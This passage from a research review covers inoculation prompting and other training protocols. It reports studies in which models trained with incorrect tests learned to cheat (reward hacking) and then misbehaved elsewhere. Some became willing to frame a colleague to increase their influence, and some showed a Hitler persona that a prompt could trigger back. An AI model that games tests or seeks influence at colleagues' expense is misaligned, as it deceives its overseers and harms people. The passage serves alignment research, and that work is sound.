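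The prompts that brought out a behaviour most strongly before training generally also protected best against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports prompts that often failed to bring out the bad advice they described, possibly because the model refused. A similar failure may explain why the Nerdy system prompt didn't keep goblins out of the rest of ChatGPT, since it asked for playfulness and not for goblins.

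Those experiments used imitation, whereas *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse elsewhere. For example, they became more willing to frame a colleague to increase their own influence. When the system prompt called the cheating acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but they did about as well on tests of other behaviour as models that had never learned to. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tried.

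Before the coding problems, they also trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged, but learning to cheat still made it misbehave elsewhere. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without the documents or the prompt. Teaching a model beforehand that encouragement is temporary might fail in the same way, even if the model could repeat the lesson perfectly.

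The main objection to inoculation is that a cue may still trigger the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on examples that had previously led it to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers when users asked for a particular format. This time they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the prompt was later removed, but restoring the prompt made the model claim to be Hitler in nearly every answer. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

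The danger is smaller when a model learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had generated itself. The original training prompt then triggered misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers. Training on written reasoning also helped, but neither change reliably removed the problem.

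Ordinary retraining can hide a behaviour in the same way. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, then trained on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers, but when a prompt resembled the coding examples, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. Developers testing whether an encouraged habit has gone should therefore include prompts similar to those used when they encouraged it.

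Several newer versions try to narrow the trigger:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares the standard method with a more selective one. Under prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the selective method let less of it through in all 36 comparisons.
- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word that means roughly "quarantine". The word "quarantine" itself still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.
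- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the words with a learned label that no user can type. On coding tasks it let less cheating through than other inoculation methods, but it failed on sycophancy and on rude replies.

A leftover trigger may be acceptable for encouragement, since a model that shows its working when a prompt mentions practice is doing roughly what it should. The greater risk is prompt dependence, in which the useful skill also stays tied to the training prompt, as the capitals partly did in GPT-4.1. None of these studies used inoculation on a behaviour that trainers wanted only temporarily, so applying it to encouragement rests on analogy.

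### How the protocols compare

The table shows how far each protocol protects the three places where encouragement can persist.

| Protocol | Reward model | Habit in the policy | Terminal goal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COACH | Yes, it has none | Only if the teacher later criticises the behaviour | Untested | Proof for exact advantages; robot demonstration |
| Short horizon | No | Prevents most loops, but not other habits | Untested | Experiment on loops |
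| Separate channels | Yes, if raters keep them apart | No | Untested | Experiment with a virtual learner; analogy for chatbots |
| Rater instructions and training | Partly | No | Untested | Experiment on other standards; analogy for encouragement |
| Fresh ratings, early ones removed | Yes | Only with further training | Untested | Calculation; proof for a related method that gives old data less weight |
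| Praise for change in progress | Only if the scale stays fixed | Removes the incentive, but may leave a habit | Untested | Proof about the best policy |
| Bonus only with success | No | No, zooming rose to 100% | Untested | Experiment |
| Fading, then testing | No | Sometimes; a small penalty helps | Tests could detect one | Experiment, with mixed results |
| Inoculation prompting | No | Partly, but similar prompts can bring it back | Untested | Experiment on unwanted traits; analogy for encouragement |
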